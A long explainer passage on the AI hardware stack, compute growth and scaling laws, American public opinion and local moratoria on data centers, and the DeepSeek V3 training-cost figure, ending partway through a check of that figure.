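# What the public and policymakers understand about AI chips, data centers and future capabilities

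## How AI is built, from chips to models, and why states compete over it

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data. Developing and running them takes specialised chips, buildings full of those chips (data centers), and a lot of electricity. The AI stack is the set of layers behind such a system: the machines that make chips, the chips, the data centers and their power supply, the training of models, and the products that people use. Most people only see the products, but governments now treat several of the other layers as matters of state power, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

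How well the public and its representatives understand this chain is an open question, and so is whether their expectations of AI lag behind the technical trends, as is commonly believed. Polls, laws and forecasts offer evidence on both questions, and some of them show that specialists misjudge badly too. Weighing that evidence requires a rough understanding of how the stack works, how long each layer takes to expand, and how fast compute, the amount of calculation that goes into AI, has been growing.

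### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

Chips start as discs of silicon called wafers. A lithography machine projects patterns of light onto the wafer, layer after layer, and the patterns become transistors and wires. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns, and the production machines that print the finest ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. It has about 83% of the whole lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Rivals still sell some of the older deep-ultraviolet machines, which print most of the layers even on an advanced chip. An EUV machine can cost $300 million, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

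ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025. In July 2026, ASML (2026) planned about 65 of its standard model for the year and 30% more for 2027, and was looking into a further 30% for 2028. Even so, MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026) reported that by October the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was calling it "very clear" that planned capacity would fall short of demand, and that some chipmakers wanted to place orders for 2030. Buyers wait more than a year for delivery. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, the company is trying to cut the time to build and test each machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less.

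The machines go to chip factories, or fabs. Nvidia, the American company that receives most of the world's spending on AI chips, owns no fabs. Like Apple and most other chip designers, it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The dominant foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The next largest were Samsung of South Korea with 5.9% and SMIC of China with 5.4%, according to the same data in the Taiwanese journalist 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips, including the simple ones in televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's share of advanced chips.

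In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that it takes two to three years to build a fab, then one to two more to bring it up to full output. A new generation of manufacturing technology takes longer still. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei put the whole path from development to volume production at five to seven years. Wei has an interest in making entry sound slow, since one of the questions concerned Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make chips in-house. An incumbent adding to an existing site can apparently move faster. According to Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, the company announced another fab in the city of Tainan in October 2026 and expects production in the first half of 2028. (The "3nm" names a generation of technology. No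 part of the chip need measure three nanometres.)

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary working memory, or DRAM, stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor so that data has only a short way to travel. Three companies make nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix of South Korea at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American firm Micron at 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The order can change quickly. Samsung had trailed SK hynix by 37 percentage points a quarter earlier, and *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports a rough estimate by the brokerage Bernstein, based on regional export statistics, that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter.

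The total supply of memory has not changed quickly. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), published in China, reports figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the quantity shipped grew by only about 4%, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. Counterpoint expects most of the big new memory fabs to start producing only in 2028.

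Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), mounts the processor and memory stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring. For some years, this little-known last step limited the supply of AI chips as much as the fabs did. TSMC is expanding its CoWoS capacity and also uses outside packaging firms, Focus Taiwan reports. It is building a pilot line for a successor that Wei expected to enter production "a couple of years later".

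### Servers, data centers and power

Contract manufacturers, mostly Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta, mount the finished chips on boards and the boards in racks. Training a large model splits one calculation across tens of thousands of chips, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the network that links them matters nearly as much as the chips. Nvidia also sells much of the networking equipment, and Broadcom, another American company, makes many of the switching chips. Server assembly can expand faster than any earlier stage of production because it needs no EUV machines, though the factories still have to wait for parts.

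The racks go into data centers. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. The largest AI data center known to Epoch AI is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Musk's company SpaceXAI. It has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. Epoch AI expects Hyperion, a data center that Meta is building, to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

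Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Most of the money comes from a few American companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Getting power is often the slowest part of a data center project. A new high-voltage line or grid connection can take longer than the building it serves, and only a few manufacturers make large gas turbines, so some developers have generated electricity on site with whatever smaller turbines they could get.

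### Training, and how to count it

The data center's owner can use it to train a model or to run one. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, often hundreds of billions of internal numbers. Developers cut text into tokens, pieces somewhat shorter than a word on average. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm slightly adjusts all the parameters so that the errors would have been a little smaller. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading model developers.

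The unit for counting the work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second, while the size of a training run is a total number of FLOP. News reports mix the two up fairly often. For the usual kind of language model, a simple rule gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

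In 2022, when AI companies still published the size of their models and training data, DeepMind described a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. One H100 doing useful work at 40% of its top speed would need about 47 years to do that much computation, and a thousand would need 17 days. The largest training run on Epoch AI's public list, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 800 times as much as Chinchilla's.

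Developers spend these sums because the return on compute has been unusually predictable. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate a model's error to its size and its data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, gave the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues found α to be about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

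The formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. It predicts a lower loss, about 1.94, for Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size and trained on nearly five times the data with a similar compute budget. Chinchilla did perform better, and developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they were trained on.

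The exponents are small, so returns diminish. With the best split between parameters and data, ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by only about 30%. People outside laboratories want to know what a model can do, and no scaling law of this kind gives the level of loss at which a model can do a company's accounts or find a flaw in a web browser. A forecaster can therefore predict the compute and the loss correctly and still be quite wrong about what the model can do.

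### Running a model, and why memory matters

Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. It takes only about two FLOP per parameter for each token, but it is still difficult because a language model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each one.

To generate one token for a single user, a chip must read all of a model's parameters from memory. If the model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, an H100, which reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, takes about 21 milliseconds to read them. The arithmetic for that token, 140 billion FLOP, takes well under one millisecond, so the processor is idle more than 99% of the time. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, therefore limits the chip to about 48 tokens per second. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed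 and the same memory bandwidth would be hardly any faster at this job.

Operators partly solve the problem by serving many users at once, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. This works until the memory fills up, because the chip must also store a record of each user's conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer. This is why HBM is so valuable, and why comparing two chips by FLOP per second alone can be misleading.

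### Where progress comes from, and how fast compute grows

AI models improve partly through bigger training runs and partly through algorithmic efficiency, which means using better methods and data to reach the same performance with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The range is wide because algorithmic progress can't be measured directly, so they inferred it from the scores of models of different dates and sizes.

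Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, developers have also improved performance by using more compute at inference. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it tends to do better on hard problems when it can write more steps. On the Epoch AI index, which combines many tests into one score, the best models have gained 14 points a year since then, compared with six a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models also get extra training that teaches them to use those steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from writing longer chains.

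Of all these inputs, training compute has the best measurements. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's dashboard puts its growth for frontier language models, the most capable ones of their time, at five times a year since 2020. A steadily multiplying quantity has a doubling time, the interval in which it grows twofold, and for a yearly growth factor g this is

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

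where ln is the natural logarithm. For g = 5 it comes to 5.2 months. Intuition does badly with such numbers. Five years of growth at that rate multiply compute by 3,125, and ten years by nearly ten million. Small disagreements swell in the same way: Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four to six times a year, and over five years that is the difference between a factor of about 1,000 and one of nearly 8,000.

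Higher spending explains most of the growth in training compute. On the same dashboard, the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises by about 49%. Together, these rates imply that compute grows slightly more than fivefold a year. Epoch AI also finds that spending drove most of the growth since 2010, when training compute for AI models of all kinds grew by a factor of 4.4 a year. Forecasts of frontier compute therefore depend largely on how much companies will be willing to spend.

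Epoch AI's dashboard describes the trends as apparently set to continue through 2030, but the group's other work gives reasons for doubt. Developers have made their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than roughly nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer could instead wait and start with better chips and methods. Frontier runs should reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five.

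The other limit is the supply of chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, while the computing power used for frontier training grows five times a year. Training can keep outpacing chip supply only while the leading developers take a growing share of the total, and Epoch AI notes that they may hold a much larger share within a few years. Their computing power could then grow no faster than chip production. The case for a slowdown late in the decade therefore seems fairly strong, since sustaining fivefold growth would require either a much faster build-out or a new source of growth. Model capabilities would not necessarily slow as much as training compute, because efficiency and inference also drive them.

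### Why states compete over the stack

A layer of the stack becomes a chokepoint when few suppliers control it and nobody can replace them soon. EUV machines are the clearest case because they come from one supplier in one country. TSMC is the next clearest. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain interpreted the company's October earnings call as an increasingly open assertion of bargaining power. HBM comes from three companies, two of them South Korean. Data centers are a weaker chokepoint because many companies in many countries can build one in a couple of years if they can get the chips and electricity.

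The concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan adds another risk. Wei told analysts in April 2026 that TSMC starts each new generation of chips there because the fabs need to be close to the research teams. On the same call, the finance chief, Wendell Huang, reassured them about supplies of helium and liquefied natural gas. The government had secured the island's gas supply "through at least May" during a crisis in the Middle East. China claims Taiwan as its territory. A blockade or war there would cut off most of the world's advanced chips, and by Wei's figures a replacement fab would take three to five years to reach full output. American governments have pressed for domestic production partly for this reason, and TSMC has now committed $265 billion to Arizona, where its second fab should begin volume production in late 2027.

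States can also use a chokepoint against each other. US administrations of both parties worked with the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, according to Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*, and China responded by speeding up work on its own machines. The main argument against relying on chokepoints is that pressure gives the other side, in this case China, a reason to build a substitute, and the leverage ends once it has one. The opposing argument is that the delay is worth having if AI improves enough in the meantime.

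Both sides can find some support in the market figures for 2026. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in a single quarter, but 蘇 attributes the growth to orders for consumer electronics, supporting chips for AI servers and a general shortage of memory. Growth from these sources doesn't require the ability to make frontier AI chips in quantity. The Chinese memory maker CXMT held 9% of the world DRAM market in the third quarter, down from 10%, and Counterpoint expected further pressure as its competitors shipped a newer generation of HBM.

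The Next Web concludes that ASML's output ultimately sets the pace at which anyone can build AI data centers. That may be about right over a decade, but it is too strong over two years, because the EUV machines already installed keep working, and TSMC has been converting equipment from an older generation of chips to a newer one and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. Huang said in July 2026, three months before ASML's warning, that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. Both could be true if TSMC reserved its machines early and the shortage falls on other buyers.

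Because of these long lead times, most of the fabs that will supply AI chips in 2028 are already under construction or on a published schedule, and anyone can look them up. It is much harder to predict what the models trained on those chips will be able to do.

### Who is forecasting, and what

Arguments about who foresaw what often involve three groups. Specialists build, study or measure AI for a living. They include researchers, engineers, the staff of AI companies and analysts at groups such as Epoch AI. Laypeople do not work on AI, however well educated they are, so a surgeon who uses a chatbot every day is a layperson in this sense. Policymakers write or apply public rules, and include legislators, ministers, regulators and their advisers. The boundaries between the groups are not sharp, since some policymakers have technical training and many investors know one layer of the stack but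 little about the others. Specialists' knowledge can also be narrow, and an expert in chip design may have no particular insight into what a model will do in five years.

A forecast about AI may concern capability, which is what a system can do under good conditions, or adoption, which is how far people and companies use it. Capability depends on compute, algorithms and training data, while adoption also depends on price, reliability, law, habit and who is liable when something goes wrong. Suppose someone predicts in 2026 that AI will prepare half of all tax returns by 2030. The prediction could fail because the software still makes mistakes, or because the software is excellent but tax authorities insist on a human signature. Only the first failure would show that the forecaster had overrated the technology. Many survey questions combine the two, such as those asking when AI will "replace"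 an occupation, so researchers can't tell from a wrong answer whether the respondent misjudged capability or adoption.

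## What Americans know about data centers and the firms behind AI

Data centers are the part of AI's physical infrastructure that people can see, and pollsters now ask about them often. In *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*, Hatfield (2026) counts more than 3,000 operating in the United States as of February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development. Over the past year, Americans turned against data centers unusually fast, while many still said they knew little about them. People may fear something they don't understand, or they may understand the local drawbacks well enough and care less about the national strategy that the buildings serve.

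### How much people know

The best baseline is Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*, a survey of 8,512 US adults in January 2026. A quarter of them had heard or read a lot about data centers, half had heard a little, and a quarter had heard nothing. These answers are self-reported, and the question, which Pew Research Center (2026) published separately, explained that data centers are buildings full of computer equipment. A month earlier, Aton (2025) had reported in *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* that most Americans had heard little or nothing about them.

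A January POLITICO poll of 2,093 adults tested knowledge more directly. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that about a quarter either didn't know what a data center was or got its main function wrong. Some thought it was a phone factory or a place where the public plays virtual reality games. Only 21% felt very confident in their answers. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported that most people still felt they didn't know a lot about data centers.

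Recognition of the companies is also uneven. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 about which companies on a list they had heard of. At least 92% knew each of the older giants, such as Google and Amazon, while 74% had heard of OpenAI, 54% of Nvidia, 47% of Anthropic, 42% of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 15% of Musk's xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, an invented company on the list, so few people were ticking boxes at random. Men were 25.5 percentage points more likely than women to have heard of Nvidia, by far the widest gender gap among the AI companies.

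Voters who recognize Nvidia's name may know it as a stock or a maker of gaming hardware without knowing that its chips train chatbots. The survey's list left out TSMC and ASML, so the results don't show how many voters know who manufactures Nvidia's chips.

### How opinion turned

In January, Pew Research Center asked people who had heard of data centers about five kinds of effects the centers have. It repeated the survey in July and August with 10,548 adults. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) gives the new results. The figures are percentages of all US adults.

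| Effect on | Mostly good, January | Not sure, January | Mostly bad, January | Mostly bad, August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The environment | 4% | 17% | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 6% | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 6% | 22% | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 25% | 17% | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 23% | 27% | 12% | 21% |

The January columns understate how many people were unsure or held negative views, because the totals include the quarter of adults who had heard nothing about data centers and gave no opinion. Among those who had heard of them, 36% weren't sure about tax revenue and 52% already thought the environmental effect was bad. Some of the later rise may therefore come from more people having heard of data centers, but it can't all come from that. If everyone had heard of them by August and opinions had otherwise stayed the same, about 40% would have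 expected harm to nearby quality of life, but 49% did.

Polls about data centers close to home show the same shift. The news company Heatmap asked an identically worded question four times, and opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to about 75% a year later, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), opposition to a data center within three miles rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. The newest result, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, is from late November.

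The direction of opinion is clear, but the level of opposition to data centers depends heavily on how the question is asked. Aton reports that 32% of respondents opposed a data center in their community in December 2025. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) found more than 60% opposed in the same month, after telling respondents, all registered voters, how many gallons of water and gigawatt-hours of electricity one large site used in a month.

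Politics and cost also affect people's answers. Plautz and Marshall report that half of adults supported building more data centers in the US when the question was neutral. When the question described a push by President Trump to develop AI by building them, support fell from 49% to 28% among people who voted for Kamala Harris, and from 36% to 15% among undecided voters. Because the second question added both Trump and AI, it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. Among people who were open to a local data center, 48% would oppose it if it added $25 a month to their energy bills.

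ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) better separates views of AI from views of data centers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants more data centers, asked about building them for different uses. For online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favour and 24% against. ITIF's press release wrongly calls the 42% a majority. For training AI models, 31% were in favour and 33% against. The buildings would look much the same from outside, so at least part of the objection is to AI.

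Dislike of AI doesn't explain the recent surge in opposition, though. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Heavy AI users opposed local data centers about as often as people who never used AI (60% and 64%). Clark and Halsey had found heavier users noticeably more supportive the previous December, so that gap may also have narrowed during the year. My best reading is that people who were already uneasy about AI began to direct that unease at local data centers. The polls are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

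### From polls to moratoria

Opposition soon led to government action. NationofChange cites a count of more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers by August 2026. Legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills by early March to temporarily halt new data centers. Oklahoma's bill would stop new construction until November 2029 while a state commission studies water, electricity rates and property values.

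New York has restricted data centers more than any other state in these accounts. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul paused their state environmental permits for up to a year. The order exempts projects whose permit applications were already complete, though news reports call it a statewide moratorium. Hatfield reports that voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose to limit or ban data centers in the November midterm elections. POLITICO counted 579 campaign advertisements about data centers in battleground races, and nearly all were hostile.

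How much opposition to data centers slows AI is uncertain. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, puts the value of stalled or blocked projects at more than $100 billion, about a tenth of what the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year. Clark and Halsey argued in February that grid connections constrained the big operators more than residents' opposition did, because those operators can expand existing sites. But most of the year's rise in opposition came after that, and a statewide permit pause can halt expansions as well as new sites.

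### Electricity and water, from one prompt to one town

Whether the opponents are right depends partly on how much electricity and water AI uses. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. Two months earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. By Google's figures, a person who sends 50 prompts a day uses less than a tablespoon of water and 12 watt-hours of electricity, as much as an average American home uses in about 35 seconds.

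Those estimates are more than a year old and leave out training. A reasoning model that writes thousands of steps, or an agent that works for hours, uses far more resources than a median prompt does. Even so, a simple request, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, uses too little to worry about.

Now take a data center that draws one gigawatt around the clock:

1 gigawatt × 24 hours = 24 billion watt-hours a day

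24 billion ÷ 0.24 = 100 billion prompts

That is about 12 prompts a day for every person on Earth. The site also uses as much electricity as roughly a million American homes. Users all over the world benefit from the site, but one regional grid supplies all its power. Much of that power may go to training rather than to answering prompts.

The same is true of water, on a smaller scale. The site in Clark and Halsey's survey was a Microsoft data center in Iowa that used 11.5 million gallons in July 2022, while training an AI model. That is about 370,000 gallons a day, or the household use of some 4,500 Americans. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that it was about 6% of the local water district's total for the month. A utility can probably cope with 6%, but several such sites in a dry county would be harder to supply.

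U.S. data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to Fortune (2026). Clark and Halsey compare the Iowa site's water use with that of seven golf courses. At the same rate, 17 billion gallons a year would supply about 860 of the country's roughly 16,000 courses. The total excludes water that power stations evaporate to generate the data centers' electricity, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated at 211 billion gallons for 2023. Accurate figures can therefore differ about twelvefold, depending on which water they count. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) quotes the Cornell engineer Fengqi You, who calls the water use for cooling "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive", which seems fair.

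Data centers' electricity use is harder to call modest. Fortune reports that they use about 4.4% of US electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018, and Ramakrishnan and Sanders cite a Berkeley Lab projection that the share could reach 11.8% by 2030. These figures cover everything data centers do, including streaming and banking as well as AI.

Plautz and Marshall cite a consultants' report that found no national effect of data centers on other customers' electricity bills so far, but linked them to higher prices in PJM, the grid that serves parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic. The Union of Concerned Scientists examined 130 transmission projects from 2024 in seven PJM states, all built solely to connect data centers. NationofChange reports that the projects cost about $4.3 billion, and that more than 95% of this went into charges on all retail customers. Someone in Virginia or Ohio who blames data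 centers for part of a higher bill is probably right, but the same complaint may well be wrong in a state with few data centers.

### A water figure that was a thousand times too high

Specialist writers also get these numbers wrong. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a widely read history of OpenAI, stated that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, challenged the figure in November 2025.

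A rough check exposes the error. Google had sought permission to use up to 169 litres of water a second, or 14.6 million litres a day. That is 166 litres a day for each of the 88,000 residents, about what a person uses at home. For the book's ratio to hold, each resident would have had to live on less than a glass of water a day. The figure for residents' consumption had been given in litres instead of cubic metres, which made it 1,000 times too small. Hao acknowledged and corrected the mistake.

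After the correction, the data center's maximum water use was about equal to the district's consumption. Masley argued that its normal use would be far lower, since a permit sets a ceiling. Still, even without the thousandfold error, residents could reasonably object to a single building with the right to double the district's water use during a long drought. Google later abandoned the water-cooled design.

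### The cost that reached everyone

People who live far from any data center have still paid for the build-out through higher phone and computer prices. The three makers of HBM, the stacked memory in AI chips, also make most of the ordinary DRAM in consumer devices, and both types of memory start from the same kind of wafer. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as standard memory, so each bit of HBM made on a wafer diverted from ordinary DRAM displaces roughly three bits of it. Data centers also buy a great deal of ordinary DRAM.

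According to Counterpoint, DRAM revenue rose to 4.69 times its level of a year earlier while volume rose to only 1.04 times, which implies that the average price per bit rose to about 4.5 times. Some of that increase reflects a shift towards costlier HBM, so the price of the memory in a phone probably rose by less. AI companies could outbid phone makers because a server earns nothing without memory, and getting it running matters more to them than a small increase in the server's price.

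Higher memory prices add most to the cost of cheap devices, relative to their retail price. Suppose a $150 phone contains $15 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $40. If memory triples in price, the cheap phone costs $30 more to make, or 20% of its retail price, while the expensive one costs $80 more, or 8%. Phone and computer makers can charge more, fit less memory or stop making their cheapest models. None of Pew Research Center's five questions would measure this cost, and shoppers have no obvious reason to connect a more expensive laptop with a data center in Virginia.

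### Ignorance, or a different judgement of the costs

*Panic! At the Data Center*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that hostility to data centers "mostly rests on misinformation and social panic". TechSpot reports that Altman has called the worries about water "fake". The knowledge polls give the claim of misinformation some support, as does the fact that changing a few words in a question can change the answers. The belief that data centers are draining the nation's water is mistaken.

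Ignorance may not be the main cause of opposition, however. Clark and Halsey tested whether better information would reduce it. They told a third of their respondents that the Iowa site's water would fill 17 Olympic pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, and another third that its electricity would run 100,000 homes or a new aluminium smelter. The rest got only the raw totals. Opposition stayed above 60% in every group. I wouldn't rely too heavily on this result, since the comparison to 100,000 homes is unlikely to reassure people. But Pew Research Center's January figures also suggest that information doesn't reduce concern. Of people who had heard a lot about data centers, 67% thought them bad for home energy costs, against 42% of those who had heard a little, although what they had heard may have been one-sided.

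Living near a data center has no consistent effect on support for new ones. Plautz and Marshall found that 53% of people within a mile of a data center supported a new one, compared with 31% of people at least 20 miles away. But in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the share of voters comfortable with new ones in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to Development Docket's summary of a Washington Post-Schar School poll, *Virginia Voters Turn Sharply Against Data Centers* (2026).

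People also seem to be weighing benefits and drawbacks more than panicking. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports a Harvard survey of 1,000 Americans from November 2025, in which 66% expected a large data center to raise electricity prices and nearly two-thirds expected it to create long-term jobs. Perceived quality of life was almost three times as closely tied to support as any other factor. Correcting claims about water use doesn't address concerns about noise or a changed landscape.

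Supporters of data centers also have misconceptions. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 55% of those in favor of a local data center mentioned job opportunities. Construction employs many people temporarily, but even a very large data center usually needs only a few hundred permanent staff, and often fewer. Better public knowledge might therefore reduce support as well as increase it.

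The national security argument for data centers persuades fewer people than its advocates hope. When The Center Square's *Poll* from June 2026 made voters choose, 54% said more data centers weren't worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% said they were important for national security and competing with China. A forced choice exaggerates the conflict between these views, since a person can hold both. But when Rainey Center tested arguments in favour of data centers, it also found that taxes and jobs worked better than China, though the China argument still had some effect.

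Many opponents may reject the premise that more AI makes the country stronger, so the majority is not necessarily ranking a power bill above national security. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, people who expected AI to harm US competition with China outnumbered those who expected it to help by 38 percentage points. Some of that could be a gap in knowledge, because the strategic argument only makes sense to someone who knows that chips and electricity limit how capable a country's AI can be. Clark and Halsey's experiment put water and power in context, but no pollster explained this link between chips, electricity and AI capability to respondents and then asked them again.

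## The DeepSeek panic of January 2025 and the six-million-dollar figure

Investors in chip companies have a stronger incentive than most voters to understand how AI is made. On January 27, 2025, many of them seem to have decided that AI needed far fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, at that point the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, attributed the fall to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek's newest models appeared to rival the best American ones and had reportedly cost less than $6 million to train.

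DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier, in late December 2024, along with V3, a general-purpose language model. On January 20 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that competed with OpenAI's o1. Both have open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them. Specialists noticed the cost immediately. In *DeepSeek v3*, a blog post from December, the programmer Simon Willison called it "by far the most interesting detail". The wider public noticed in late January. According to Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, more than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app over the weekend before the crash, and it overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded iPhone app.

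Many people mistook V3's training cost for R1's, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* says public discussion kept confusing the two stages. Turning V3 into R1 cost only about $295,000 at the price per chip-hour DeepSeek assumed for V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 512 chips ran for about 198 hours to train an experimental version and about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to about 147,000.

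Kahn also wrote that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop. The full model has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. DeepSeek had released much smaller models trained on R1's answers, and some of those run on laptops.

### What the figure covers

DeepSeek gave the calculation in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 2.664 million of those hours. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour and got $5.576 million.

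DeepSeek stated plainly that the six-million-dollar figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, data collection, the extra training for R1, and the chips used to answer users' questions. It uses a rental price to approximate the cost of owning the chips, but only for the roughly two months of the training run.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. Calling that the price of V3 would be just as misleading, because DeepSeek shares the machines with High-Flyer, and the two companies use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training.

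### Checking the number

Some people in the industry thought DeepSeek was hiding something. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said it had secretly obtained 50,000 H100s. Anyone who knew the rule of thumb that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6 × N × D) could test DeepSeek's claim about V3 in a few minutes.

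V3 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many smaller networks, only a few of which process each token. N is therefore the 37 billion parameters active for each token, not the full 671 billion. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ (2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 330 trillion FLOP per second per chip

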